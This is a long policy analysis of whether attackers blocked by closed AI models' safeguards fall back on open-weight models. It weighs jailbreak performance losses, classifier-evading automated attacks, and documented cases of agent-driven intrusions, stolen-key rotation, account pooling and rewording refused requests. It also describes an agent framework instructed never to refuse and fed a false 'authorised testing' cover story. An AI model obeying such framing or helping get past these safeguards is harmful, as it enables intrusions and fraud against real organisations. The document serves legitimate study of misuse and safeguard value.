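Here *a* is the model's accuracy on plain questions and *a*ⱼ its accuracy with a jailbreak. A model that falls from 80% to 60% has lost a quarter of its accuracy. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of prompting for the answer and kept the best, as a determined attacker would.

The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Ciphers made up 19 of the 28 jailbreaks and accounted for much of the difference, because the stronger models could read disguised text that Haiku couldn't. Every model above Haiku lost less than 10% under role-play and similar jailbreaks. Real attackers favour simple cover stories, so they have probably lost very little performance.

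A jailbreak that preserves the model's ability is only useful if it also gets past the external safeguards. When Zhu and colleagues tried the 28 jailbreaks with 25 harmful biology requests, Anthropic's classifiers blocked nearly all attempts for most of the jailbreaks. Some complicated ciphers got past the classifiers more than half the time but reduced the model's ability by about a third. Only an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking did well on both measures, evading the classifiers 92% to 100% of the time while reducing the model's ability by less than 5%. It finds jailbreaks through repeated trials against the classifiers, so it suits an attacker with technical skill and a way to keep access while the trials run.

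The loss was larger on tasks that need more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, it was 12.0% on questions that mostly test recall of biology and 21.8% on difficult science questions. In a preliminary test of a version of Opus 4.6 working as an agent, the average loss was 40% across a smaller group of jailbreaks. Hacking a network is also long, multi-step work, so the 40% may be a better guide to hacking than the 7.7%, though it comes from a single task.

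CAISI's ExploitBench scores give an idea of how large a loss would cancel out a closed model's advantage. In its July tests, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, slightly lower than in the later joint assessment, and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%. A jailbreak would have to cost Opus 4.8 about 44% of its score before GLM-5.2 caught up:

1 − 21.4/38.1 ≈ 0.44

For Mythos Preview, which scored 57.2%, the threshold is about 63%. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure the loss on ExploitBench, so we don't know whether it would reach these thresholds. A 40% loss would leave Opus 4.8 barely ahead of GLM-5.2, while a loss under 10% would preserve most of its advantage. On ability alone, a closed model is usually still the better choice for an attacker with a working jailbreak, provided the jailbreak is simple or the closed model is well ahead.

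### Biology and fraud

AISI warns against applying its results to anything except hacking, and there is much less evidence about other kinds of misuse.

CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biology questions. The model answered fewer than other Chinese models did, but far more than the American models, and in more detail. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, as they had with the cyber requests. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the test doesn't show that GLM-5.2 would help anyone make a weapon.

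General science tests suggest that an attacker might lose less by switching models in biology than in hacking. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, compared with 90.9% for Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. On ExploitBench, the same two closed models scored nearly twice as high as GLM-5.2. Exam questions are a poor guide to laboratory work, though, because a model can answer them correctly without being able to help a beginner whose experiment has gone wrong. Filtering the training data could also keep an open-weight model from learning the most dangerous material, even if it scores well in the rest of biology.

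The main evidence on fraud comes from criminals' own products, because neither AISI nor CAISI tested for fraud in these evaluations. EvilTokens, the phishing service that Check Point documented, relies on two Llama models that are old and small compared with GLM-5.3. If those models are good enough for a commercial crime service, a gap of a few months at the frontier can hardly matter to a fraudster. Nobody has shown how many more people a better model would deceive.

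### What it takes to run a copy

The hardware needed to run a model depends mainly on its size. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 has 750 billion parameters. CAISI ran a compact version that stores most parameters in one byte each, so the weights take up about 750 gigabytes. The H200, a data-centre chip CAISI used, holds 141 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill more than five of them. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, so running it takes a server with about eight such chips.

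Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and, stored in the same way, would need about 20 H200s. It uses only 104 billion of them for any one token, which reduces computation, but all of them have to be in memory because the next token may use different ones.

A state agency or a well-funded gang could buy this equipment. Others could rent it from a cloud company, as CAISI did. The cloud company would have the customer's account and payment records and could shut the server down after a complaint, but it wouldn't normally read the prompts. Setting up a model across many chips also takes more technical skill than using a chatbot.

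Small models are far easier to run than large ones. Llama 3.1 8B takes about 8 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, so it fits on a gaming graphics card. A fraudster can therefore run a private model on a home computer. Someone who wants an agent to break into company networks needs a larger model, which requires a data-centre server or somebody else's service.

Some attackers may be able to use a model on a stranger's computer. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 computers in 130 countries that were running Ollama, a popular program for open-weight models, and were reachable from the open internet. Nearly half were set up to let the model use tools as well as write text. Anyone who finds such a computer may be able to send it prompts without an account, at the owner's expense, and an investigation would lead to the owner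 first.

The count covers exposed computers, most of which were probably exposed by a mistake in their owners' settings. It doesn't show how many of them criminals have used. Few are likely to have enough memory to run GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so criminals could more plausibly use them to write phishing emails than to carry out autonomous attacks.

### Three options compared

The table compares the options for someone after a closed model has refused their plain request. The prices are for AISI's 100-million-token runs on the simulated network.

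| | Jailbroken closed model | Open-weight model through its maker's service | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The best available, less whatever the jailbreak costs | About four to seven months behind at hacking | The same as the service for the full model, much lower for one that fits a home computer |
| Cost | About $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | About $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro | Free weights, but the user pays for hardware or rents it |
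| Hardware | Any computer with an internet connection | Any computer with an internet connection | About eight data-centre chips for GLM-5.2, a gaming graphics card for a small model |
| Skill | Little where a cover story works, a lot against the strongest safeguards | Little | Moderate for a small model, considerable for a large one |
| Refusals | Most likely, and the company can add more | Fewer, though the service may add filters | Few in the original, almost none in an altered version |
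| Traceability | The company can log every prompt | The company can log every prompt | No outside record of prompts, but a rented server leaves a payment trail |
| Risk of a ban | Real, especially after repeated failures | Possible, but how often it happens is unknown | None from the developer, though a cloud company can close a rented server |

Evidence is scarcest for the maker's own service. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and notes that Z.AI's service might give different results, particularly for safeguards, since Z.AI can add filters there. UK AISI and CAISI published their first results for Kimi K3 a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights, so they presumably tested it on a hosted service. If so, that service let them attempt both exploit development and network attacks, but Moonshot may have treated official evaluators differently from an unknown customer.

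How much an attacker worries about a service's logs may also depend on whether they mainly fear being identified or being banned. Police in Europe or the United States may find it harder to get records from a company in China than from one in California, which would make a Chinese service safer for some criminals even if it logs everything. The same logs would be a serious risk for a hacker attacking Chinese targets.

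How much an attacker loses by switching to an open-weight model depends on the crime. A fraudster loses little with a small downloaded model, because it writes well enough and the fraudster may already own a computer that can run it. A hacker who wants an agent to move through a company's network loses more, since even GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of Irregular's 13 scenarios. That hacker has a stronger reason to keep trying to jailbreak a closed model, or to use the closed model for tasks it will accept and send only the refused ones to an open-weight model.

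## Have blocked attackers moved to open-weight models?

A few blocked attackers probably have moved to open-weight models. One is a Spanish-speaking hacker in Cisco Talos' logs, who switched to an uncensored model when the first model resisted. Other attackers, including state-backed groups, have used Chinese open-weight models in real break-ins, but investigators can rarely show that a refusal or ban came first. Many of the attackers banned by closed-model companies have instead worked hard to regain access.

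### A hacker with four AI tools

The case people cite most often as evidence of fallback to open-weight models came to light by accident. A hacker in Zhuhai, China, sent an AI agent an instruction over Telegram, and the agent responded by starting a file server that exposed the hacker's whole home directory to the internet. Researchers at Unit 42, the threat-intelligence team of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, found attack scripts, lists of targets, AI settings and records of some AI sessions. The hacker used the names knaithe and KnYuan.

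Knaithe had set up four AI tools.

| Tool | Model | Route of access | What the recovered files contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent, an open-source agent framework | DeepSeek | DeepSeek's own service | Logs of autonomous attacks |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | A third-party proxy | Signs of use in folders where knaithe developed attacks, but no conversations |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus | The same proxy | Ten entries in three sessions: model checks, connection tests and one request to install software |
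| Qwen Code | Qwen, GLM-5, Kimi and MiniMax | Alibaba's service | Two sessions |

In a session on 7 May 2026, DeepSeek worked from a single instruction, as far as the researchers could tell. It searched for computers running a program with a known flaw, found 84, and tried to break into one with a vulnerable version. The attack failed because of how the owner had set up the program. DeepSeek then compared ten families of software and chose n8n, a popular tool for automating office tasks, which 25,209 exposed systems in China were running. It sampled about 100 of them, checked about 40, and found three with vulnerable versions. Its attacks on those three also failed, because they needed a web form open to anyone and the targets' forms required a login. DeepSeek scanned more than 50 other systems without finding a way in, and the log ends there.

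All the confirmed break-ins came from knaithe's manual work. Of more than 460 targets attacked by either method, knaithe stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. A file knaithe had deleted listed an unknown number of further targets.

The files contain no confirmed break-in by DeepSeek, so this case can't show that an open-weight model made up for whatever knaithe had lost elsewhere. Unit 42 argues that the autonomous attacks came close to working, since only the targets' settings stopped them and a less careful owner would have been exposed. That seems a fair warning about what such agents can do.

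### Did a refusal send knaithe to DeepSeek?

OpenAI confirmed to Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules. Before the researchers told OpenAI about the case, further attempts had already led its systems to flag and disable an account that it believes is linked to this campaign. This is unusually good evidence because logs from an attacker's server rarely come with a statement from the company that blocked the attacker.

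The researchers say knaithe's limited use of Claude Code and Codex is consistent with someone trying out the products on the market. They also conclude that the Western companies' controls "likely" limited how useful those models were for autonomous attacks, and that this likely led knaithe to choose the most permissive model. Both explanations could be true, since a hacker comparing products would notice which ones refuse.

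The published account doesn't date the ban, though, so we don't know whether knaithe started using DeepSeek before or after losing the OpenAI account. DeepSeek would be a fallback only if the ban came first, for example if OpenAI disabled the account in April and knaithe turned to DeepSeek in May.

Knaithe also used DeepSeek for work that other AI companies would probably have allowed, since defenders need the same information. Knaithe maintained an alert service that collected news of software flaws from 17 sources, used DeepSeek to pick out the exploitable ones and sent alerts over Telegram. This suggests Knaithe had some reason to use DeepSeek besides the fact that it complied with requests to attack strangers' computers.

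The attacks run by the open-weight model failed, and Codex, a closed model, may have contributed to the ones that succeeded. Unit 42 calls it "notable" that the folders where knaithe had given Codex full access match the successful campaigns. It could not verify that Codex had helped, because knaithe had limited the local storage of Codex's responses.

Some accounts of the case go beyond this evidence. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, says that Western platforms in general refused offensive tasks. OpenAI confirmed refusals, but there is no evidence that Claude refused anything. The recovered Claude Code sessions contained only setup and connection tests, so they included no offensive tasks for Claude to refuse. Knaithe may have used Claude at other times, but nobody has published a record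 of it.

Knaithe also used DeepSeek's own hosted service instead of downloading the model, so DeepSeek could record the agent's requests and, under its terms, could have closed the account. DeepSeek interfered less, but Knaithe still depended on it. The same attacks would have been possible if DeepSeek had kept its weights secret and run its service in the same way.

Unit 42's *Next Exploit Opportunities* (2026) also lists the combination of DeepSeek and Hermes Agent among its topics. It describes a criminal who coordinated password theft, telephone fraud and database copying. The criminal bypassed AI safety controls, which doesn't indicate a move to another model.

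### Break-ins with GLM and DeepSeek

Stronger evidence that open-weight models can do an attacker's work came in November. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes a group that used Cairn, an open-source agent framework for penetration testing. According to *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026), the group ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026 and broke into, or took data from, ten of them.

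Cairn has the model review what it has confirmed about a target, choose one action and carry it out. It records the result and repeats the process until the model reaches the goal or runs out of options. Operations lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours. The attackers often typed little more than a web domain and a one-line goal.

The attackers reached more than a million member records at an American teachers' union. They guessed dozens of working passwords at a standards body and overwrote a document for a live ballot there. They also created new administrator accounts at a semiconductor company. The researchers have moderate confidence that this was intelligence collection linked to China, and they believe one person or a small team ran all of it. A task against one supplier began with details of its remote-access system already filled in, so somebody had done part of the work beforehand.

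The attackers used GLM-5.2, from Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), for 13 of the operations, DeepSeek V4 Flash for eight and V4 Pro for four. When Flash failed against a target, they sometimes tried again with Pro. An investigator who saw only the change of model could easily have thought they switched because they had been blocked.

Neither company's model refused anything. Cairn's standard instructions tell the model not to refuse, and the attackers added a claim that every job was authorised testing. They gave this cover story to both companies' models, which is reuse in the same loose sense as in the case of the hacker who used Claude and Codex. The cover story may not have been necessary, since GLM-5.2 had refused none of CAISI's exploit-building tasks.

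The campaign shows that a small team can break into real organisations with open-weight models, at least where the weaknesses are familiar, such as poor passwords and unpatched software. Unit 42 found that AI had increased the number of attacks and the range of targets, but not the attacks' complexity. *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries* (Jones, 2026) likewise reports that the combination let the group work on a larger scale than people typing commands could. None of this shows that a closed model had blocked the group first.

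Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, reports that at least three other groups have used Cairn, some of them for financial theft. Their attacks can't simply be counted as attacks with open-weight models, because Cairn is a framework and the user supplies the model.

### Which model did the attackers use?

TeamT5, the Taiwanese security firm that also reported on Slime22, makes the broadest claim about Chinese hackers. According to OODA Loop's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*, the firm says state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to write malware. TeamT5 could not always tell which model a group had used, but it found that DeepSeek's models are popular with hackers in general.

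This comparison can't show how much of the doubling in attacks AI caused. The groups may also have received more orders or hired more people, and TeamT5 may have become better at finding them. The contribution of open-weight models is even harder to determine, because some of the attacks used unidentified models and Slime22 used Claude Code. Suppose attacks rose from 100 to 200 and investigators could identify the model in only 40 of the later ones. Even if 30 of those 40 used DeepSeek, investigators would still know little about the other 160.

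Malicious code usually carries no record of which model wrote it. Google Threat Intelligence Group examined code from a criminal group that planned to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. The code had textbook formatting, long explanatory comments and an invented severity score, so Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped to find and exploit the flaw. Google didn't believe the model was Gemini, but it didn't name another.

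Malware that contacts a model while it runs is easier to trace, because the program has to contain the model's name and address. In November 2025, Google described PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian state group APT28 used against Ukraine. The malware sent requests to one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models through Hugging Face's hosted service and received commands for collecting files and information from the infected computer.

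PROMPTSTEAL is useful evidence because its operators were Russian, so a preference for Chinese-language products can't explain their choice of model. But it is poor evidence that blocked attackers fall back on open-weight models, because a closed model might well have answered the same requests. Asking how to list a computer's settings and copy its documents looks like ordinary administration, and Gemini answered requests from the malware HONESTCUE. Hugging Face could also have cut off the operators' accounts, as Google can with Gemini accounts.

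Investigators can misread cases in which attackers combine products. Deepwatch, a security company, describes a campaign in which DeepSeek V4 Pro planned attacks and rewrote code when an attempt failed, while Claude Code carried out the commands. Deepwatch presents this division as a way to avoid the guardrails of Western models. The description resembles an operation that Hunt.io found on an exposed server, where the Claude Code software ran with DeepSeek as its model. If it is the same operation, the attackers may have avoided Claude's refusals because they weren't using a Claude model. Either way, they used both products together, so the case isn't an example of attackers leaving one for the other.

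### Getting back in after a ban

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several groups that went to considerable trouble to use Claude. Banned attackers would have little reason to return if open-weight models were a good enough substitute.

A French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist built a scanner to find AI keys that companies had left exposed in published software, checked which ones worked, and rotated between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, and the hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

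Members of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, switched to using victims' AI keys for their attack work during break-ins. So did the Russian-speaking attacker who targeted about 30 AI companies in search of an unreleased Claude model. That attacker already had working keys to several companies' AI services but still tried more than a dozen routes to the unreleased model, so they wanted something better than the models on general sale. An open-weight model several months behind the best closed ones would have been a poor replacement.

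Anthropic describes a market that supplies such people. Some criminal groups only steal AI keys and logins, which brokers sell to unauthorised resellers and hackers. The resellers use each key until its allowance runs out, then replace it. A buyer gets computing time at the key owner's expense, and the owner appears responsible for the attack.

Less skilled operators also prefer to keep their access. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake political news in Bengali, including at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. Writing fake headlines hardly requires a frontier model, though Claude may have written better Bengali than the alternatives the person knew. Anthropic says the person rotated accounts to get around usage limits as well as detection, so the number of accounts doesn't show how many times the person was banned. Anthropic banned the accounts and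 expected the person to try again with new ones.

Google Threat Intelligence Group found account pooling among state-linked hackers as well. A China-linked group it calls UNC5673, which targets governments in South and Southeast Asia, used software that combines Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Another, UNC6201, tried to use a program that signs up for premium accounts and cancels them immediately, which limits the effect of any ban.

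The pools suggest that a banned attacker may turn first to another closed model. When one company closes an account, software that already has logins for two others can continue with little interruption. But Google doesn't report that the group's software sent requests refused by one company to another, and it says another purpose of pooling was to share costs.

In one case in Kenya, an operator may have moved from one closed model to another. OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform. Anthropic then investigated and found an operation using Claude to write political posts in batches of 50, made to look like the opinions of ordinary Kenyans. The operator may have moved to Claude after OpenAI's bans, or may have been using both services all along.

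### Changing the request after a refusal

These attackers were mostly trying to get around access limits. Anyone who steals a key or buys a stolen one must expect to get useful answers with it. The cases are good evidence that bans alone often don't drive people to open-weight models. They are weaker evidence about attackers who still have an account but can't get the model to do what they want.

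Anthropic's report includes several refusals of this kind, and after two of them the operator kept using Claude and asked for something milder. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator changed the story to rely on anonymous sources. Claude also refused the makers of a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia at several points, including over a file of false allegations against a politician. They negotiated for more neutral wording and kept building the platform. The hacker in the OALABS case responded to blocks in much the same way.

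Rewording a request is quicker than setting up another model, so it makes sense for attackers to try that first. For the same reason, a partial refusal may not lead them to switch models. The operator in the Central African Republic still got a propaganda article, though a less dangerous one, and had no need to test whether DeepSeek would name the supposed militants.

But that conclusion depends on what Anthropic could observe. The operator could have taken the refused request to an open-weight model and come back to Claude for everything else. Anthropic would have seen only a refusal followed by a milder request.

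Some operators in the report used other models alongside Claude for reasons unrelated to safeguards. The hacktivist had AI agents check findings from different models. The fake-news operator in Bangladesh had Claude write 1,500 image descriptions, which probably went to another company's model because Claude couldn't produce pictures.

### Other reasons to choose a Chinese model

Refusals by other models are one of several plausible reasons attackers have used Chinese models, and most of the known cases involve people who were likely to use those models anyway.

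**Price.** DeepSeek V4-Pro cost far less to run than Claude Opus in AISI's tests. An agent that tries thousands of targets processes a lot of text, so the difference adds up. Unit 42 thinks DeepSeek checked only a small sample of knaithe's 25,209 possible targets to save computing, which suggests that cost mattered even with a cheap model. But attackers with stolen keys may pay nothing for Claude, so price gives them little reason to switch.

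**Availability.** Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in mainland China, while DeepSeek and Qwen were available directly. Knaithe reached Claude and Codex through a proxy, which Unit 42 interprets as an attempt to be harder to trace, but someone in Zhuhai would have needed a workaround in any case. American services can also become unavailable for reasons unrelated to a user's behaviour. *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) reported that Anthropic's worldwide suspension of its Fable 5 model in June 2026 gave Chinese developers a chance to win ordinary customers. The suspension can't explain knaithe's choice, because the DeepSeek session took place in May, but it could have influenced people choosing a model later in the year.

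Determined users get round these restrictions. Anthropic found a Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, that used Claude in a campaign against roughly 50 organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates. Three Iranian state-aligned propaganda operations used foreign phone numbers and software that hid their location to reach Claude, which Anthropic blocks in Iran. The restrictions still make closed models less convenient, which may be enough to lead someone with no strong preference to use an open-weight model instead.

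Attackers may choose a model because it suits their language or because they already use it. The Cairn attackers wrote their cover story in Chinese, but language alone is a weak explanation because the Changsha group managed with Claude. Habit is more plausible for knaithe, whose alert service already depended on DeepSeek.

**Fear of being identified.** A Chinese state hacker may not want an American company to hold a record of their targets. This reason is hard to distinguish from fear of refusal, since both lead an attacker to keep sensitive work away from American models. But the fear of being identified would apply even if those models never refused anything.

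Comparing the tasks an attacker gives to each model can help separate refusals from other reasons for choosing an open-weight model, such as price, language and availability. Those other reasons apply to harmless tasks as much as harmful ones, so an attacker who chose DeepSeek because it was cheap would probably use it for both. One who pays for a closed model to do translations but uses an open-weight model for fraud is more likely to be avoiding the closed model's safeguards or the company's monitoring.

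The phishing service EvilTokens fits the second pattern, since it used OpenAI's model only for translation and Llama for the fraud. Knaithe fits the first pattern better, having used DeepSeek for both the news-sorting and the attacks. Refusals could still be a reason in that case, but they are less necessary as an explanation. The comparison isn't possible for the Cairn group, because all its known operations were attacks.

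There is no evidence that OpenAI had refused any request from EvilTokens before its makers chose Llama. They may have chosen it because they expected OpenAI to refuse their requests or ban them. Safeguards also deter attackers who avoid closed models for this reason, but those attackers leave no refusals for investigators to find. Counting only confirmed cases of fallback therefore underestimates how many attackers the safeguards have turned away.

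### What each company can see

Reports by closed-model companies will nearly always contain more attackers who stayed than attackers who left, whatever most attackers do.

Suppose closed-model companies ban 100 attackers. Fifty open new accounts with the company that banned them, 20 sign up with another closed-model company, and 30 switch to open-weight models on their own hardware. If each company catches 40% of the attackers on its service, they find 20 of those who came back and eight of those who switched companies, though these eight look like new customers unless someone shares the earlier ban. Nobody monitors the 30 using open-weight models, but a security firm finds one who left a server exposed.

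In a hypothetical example, 50 blocked attackers return to the same company and 30 move to an open-weight model, but the published record contains only 20 returns and one possible move. A reader might conclude that returning was 20 times as common as moving. The same problem affects any comparison between a monitored service and an unmonitored, downloaded model.

Hosted open-weight models fall in between. DeepSeek could see what its new customers asked for, and could compare them with a list of people banned elsewhere if it had one. But the researchers learned about knaithe's use of DeepSeek from the hacker's own server, and the evidence of a ban came from OpenAI.

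Security firms have a different bias. TeamT5 studies Chinese state-linked hackers, who have easy access to Chinese models, so its findings are a poor guide to what a banned fraudster in France or Brazil would do. Exposed servers overrepresent people whose agents act without supervision, since knaithe's own agent caused the leak. Anthropic selects notable cases, so its report is much more likely to include an attempt to steal an unreleased model than a scammer who left after one refusal.

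Least is known about that scammer. A user who disappears after a refusal may have given up, found another closed model or downloaded a model that never refuses, and the company's records would look the same in all three cases. OpenAI and Unit 42 came closest to resolving this when they compared knaithe's files with OpenAI's account records. But they didn't publish the date of the ban, so it is unclear whether knaithe was already using DeepSeek when OpenAI closed the account.

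## What are safeguards on closed models worth while open-weight models are available?

A refusal or a ban prevents little harm if the attacker then does the same thing with another model. Some commentators conclude that safeguards on closed models are hardly worth having. Their argument has three premises: blocked attackers look for another model, an open-weight model is good enough for their purpose, and switching is easy.

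Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, applies this argument to hacking. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren, who writes a newsletter on security policy, responded that trying to keep dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle". Uren argues that governments should put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing their own and companies' systems.

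### How well the premises hold

Uren gives no figure for how many blocked attackers switch models. The main example is the hacker in the OALABS logs, who had little reason to switch because rewording a blocked request usually worked. This is good evidence that two closed models from late 2025 had weak safeguards against hacking, but weak safeguards would be worth little even if no open-weight models existed. Evidence on the first premise has to come from attackers whom a safeguard stopped. A few probably moved to open-weight models, while others made great efforts to regain access to closed ones.

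The second premise holds for routine break-ins. Uren writes that the same hacker could now get as much automation from Qwen 3.6 on local hardware. Uren cites no test of this, but the claim is plausible because the group that used the Cairn framework got into real organisations with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek a few months later. Uren had written in June that attackers couldn't simply ask an open-weight model to run a whole campaign, and Cairn's users came close to doing that. The premise is weaker for harder work, because the best closed models are still well ahead.

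How easily an attacker can switch to an open-weight model depends on where they run it. Signing up for a hosted model takes minutes, while running a large one privately requires a data-centre server. Uren wants policymakers to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as strong as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. Switching would then be very easy, but the best open-weight models of 2026 are far too large for a desktop.

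An attacker can also switch to a closed model with poor safeguards, which requires no special hardware. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems, while other systems took specialists many hours to jailbreak. More capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak. Across the models in one public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness, and AISI attributes most of the difference to how much work the developer put into safeguards. Even if every open-weight model were removed from the internet, attackers blocked by one closed model could therefore still switch to a less protected one.

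The same edition of Uren's newsletter contains a good reply to the substitution argument, in an item about how police action against malware hinders criminals even when they find other tools. Police disrupted a program called Bumblebee in May 2024, and it was back by October. Two others returned within three and six months. Criminals who lost their usual tools moved to Rhadamanthys, which steals passwords, until police took that down too. Uren compares the work to mowing a lawn. He cites the security company Proofpoint, which found that the disruption forced criminals to spend time and effort rebuilding their methods, and made them distrust one another and restrict whom they sold to.

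Bans on AI accounts should have some of the same effect. The effect is probably smaller, because many agent frameworks let users change models in the settings, which is much less work than rebuilding an attack around new malware.

### A simple model of harm averted

This example uses invented numbers to show how the premises combine. Suppose 100 attackers want to use a closed model. If it had no safeguards, 60% of them would succeed, resulting in 60 successful attacks.

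Now the developer adds safeguards that stop 80 of the 100. The other 20 get through and succeed at the old rate, which gives 12 successful attacks. Of the 80, 10 give up and 70 switch to an open-weight model. The total number of successful attacks then depends on how good that model is.

| Success rate with the open-weight model | Successful attacks by those who switch | Total successful attacks | Harm averted |
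|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42 | 54 | 10% |
| 40% | 28 | 40 | 33% |
| 10% | 7 | 19 | 68% |

The general formula is:

share of harm averted = *s* × (1 − *d* × *r*)

Here *s* is the share of attackers the safeguards stop (0.8 in the example), *d* is the share of those stopped attackers who switch (70/80, or 0.875), and *r* is the open-weight model's success rate divided by the closed model's (1, 2/3 and 1/6 in the three rows).

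The substitution argument assumes that *d* and *r* are both close to 1. If they are, even a perfect safeguard prevents almost no harm, but if either is well below 1, the safeguard is worth having. The example favors the argument by assuming that seven in eight blocked attackers switch, yet the safeguards still prevent two-thirds of the harm when the open-weight model is weak.

The formula also gives the value of improving a safeguard. Raising *s* from 0.8 to 0.9 averts another 1.25% of the harm when *r* is 1, and another 8.5% when *r* is 1/6. A developer gets the most from extra work on safeguards where its model is furthest ahead of open-weight models.

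Measured values of *r* vary widely. On AISI's simulated network, Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten runs and one of the best closed models succeeded in six, which gives an *r* of 1/6, though ten runs are too few for a precise estimate. GLM-5.3 built working exploits almost as often as Claude Mythos Preview, which gives about 0.9. These tests ran the closed models with their external safeguards off or relaxed, so they compare what the models can do, as the formula requires. For fraud, *r* is probably close to 1 already, since a commercial crime service uses two old Llama models.

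### What the model leaves out

The formula's biggest omission is attackers who return with a new account or a stolen key. Suppose that of the 80 attackers whom the safeguards stop, 40 get back to the closed model and succeed at the old rate, 30 switch to an open-weight model, and ten give up. If *b* is the share who return, the formula becomes *s* × (1 − *b* − *d* × *r*), with *b* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.375. When *r* is 1/6, the share of harm averted falls from 68% to 35%. When *r* is 1, it stays at 10%, because it no longer matters which model the attackers choose. While open-weight models are well behind, attackers who return may therefore reduce the value of safeguards more than those who switch to open-weight models.

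The model also treats all attackers as equally dangerous. Safeguards mostly stop people with little skill or patience, and those who get through are likely to do more harm each. If the 20 who get through would have caused half of all the harm, the safeguards stop attackers responsible for the other half, so *s* should be 0.5 rather than 0.8.

Lower cost can offset lower capability. An attacker who pays a sixtieth of the price per attempt can try many more targets, so *r* has to be based on each attacker's total results rather than the success rate per attempt. A cheap model that fails most of the time could still produce as many break-ins as an expensive one if the targets are plentiful and easy.

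Delay also reduces harm. An attacker who loses five weeks of a year to finding and setting up another model does roughly 10% less harm that year, even if the new model is just as good. But the calculation overstates the benefit of safeguards by counting no harm from the ten attackers who give up, when some of them would carry on without AI.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US government was partly about what other models can do. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality as they logged on, so it switched both off for everybody.

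According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit it. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, reported that Amazon's findings prompted the order and that the White House was worried about China's access to the model. Fortune (2026) said the government's concern was that the models could be jailbroken.

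It may not have been the only reason. *GLM-5.2 passes the frontier vibe check* (2026), a news digest, cites a WIRED report that officials were concerned about alleged Chinese ties at SK Telecom, a Korean company with access to Mythos. The government's letter gave no details of its national security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

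Anthropic answered with a version of the substitution argument, saying in its first statement that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. When it tested this, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all identified the flaws described in Amazon's report, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

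The argument is much narrower than Uren's. For the tasks in Amazon's report, *r* was about 1, so blocking Fable 5 from doing them would prevent almost no harm. That doesn't settle how much the safeguards are worth for tasks that only the strongest models can do, and Anthropic says the jailbreak unlocked none of those. Anthropic has since proposed that the industry score jailbreaks on four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools (including weaker AI models), how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it.

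Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. By Anthropic's own account, the dispute ended with a safeguard that inconveniences legitimate users to block something that a free model will do. Anthropic may still have needed to add it to get the model back.

### Months in which to prepare

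AISI accepts that safeguards won't prevent all misuse. The cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly, so more developers can afford to build one, and some of them will protect it badly or publish the weights. Strong safeguards on the leading models can still delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. AISI calls the time before then an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can use the same ability and governments can strengthen their rules.

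The buffer for Claude Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits lasted about four months, until GLM-5.3 came out. A software company can fix a known flaw in that time, but a hospital that has to replace old equipment probably can't.

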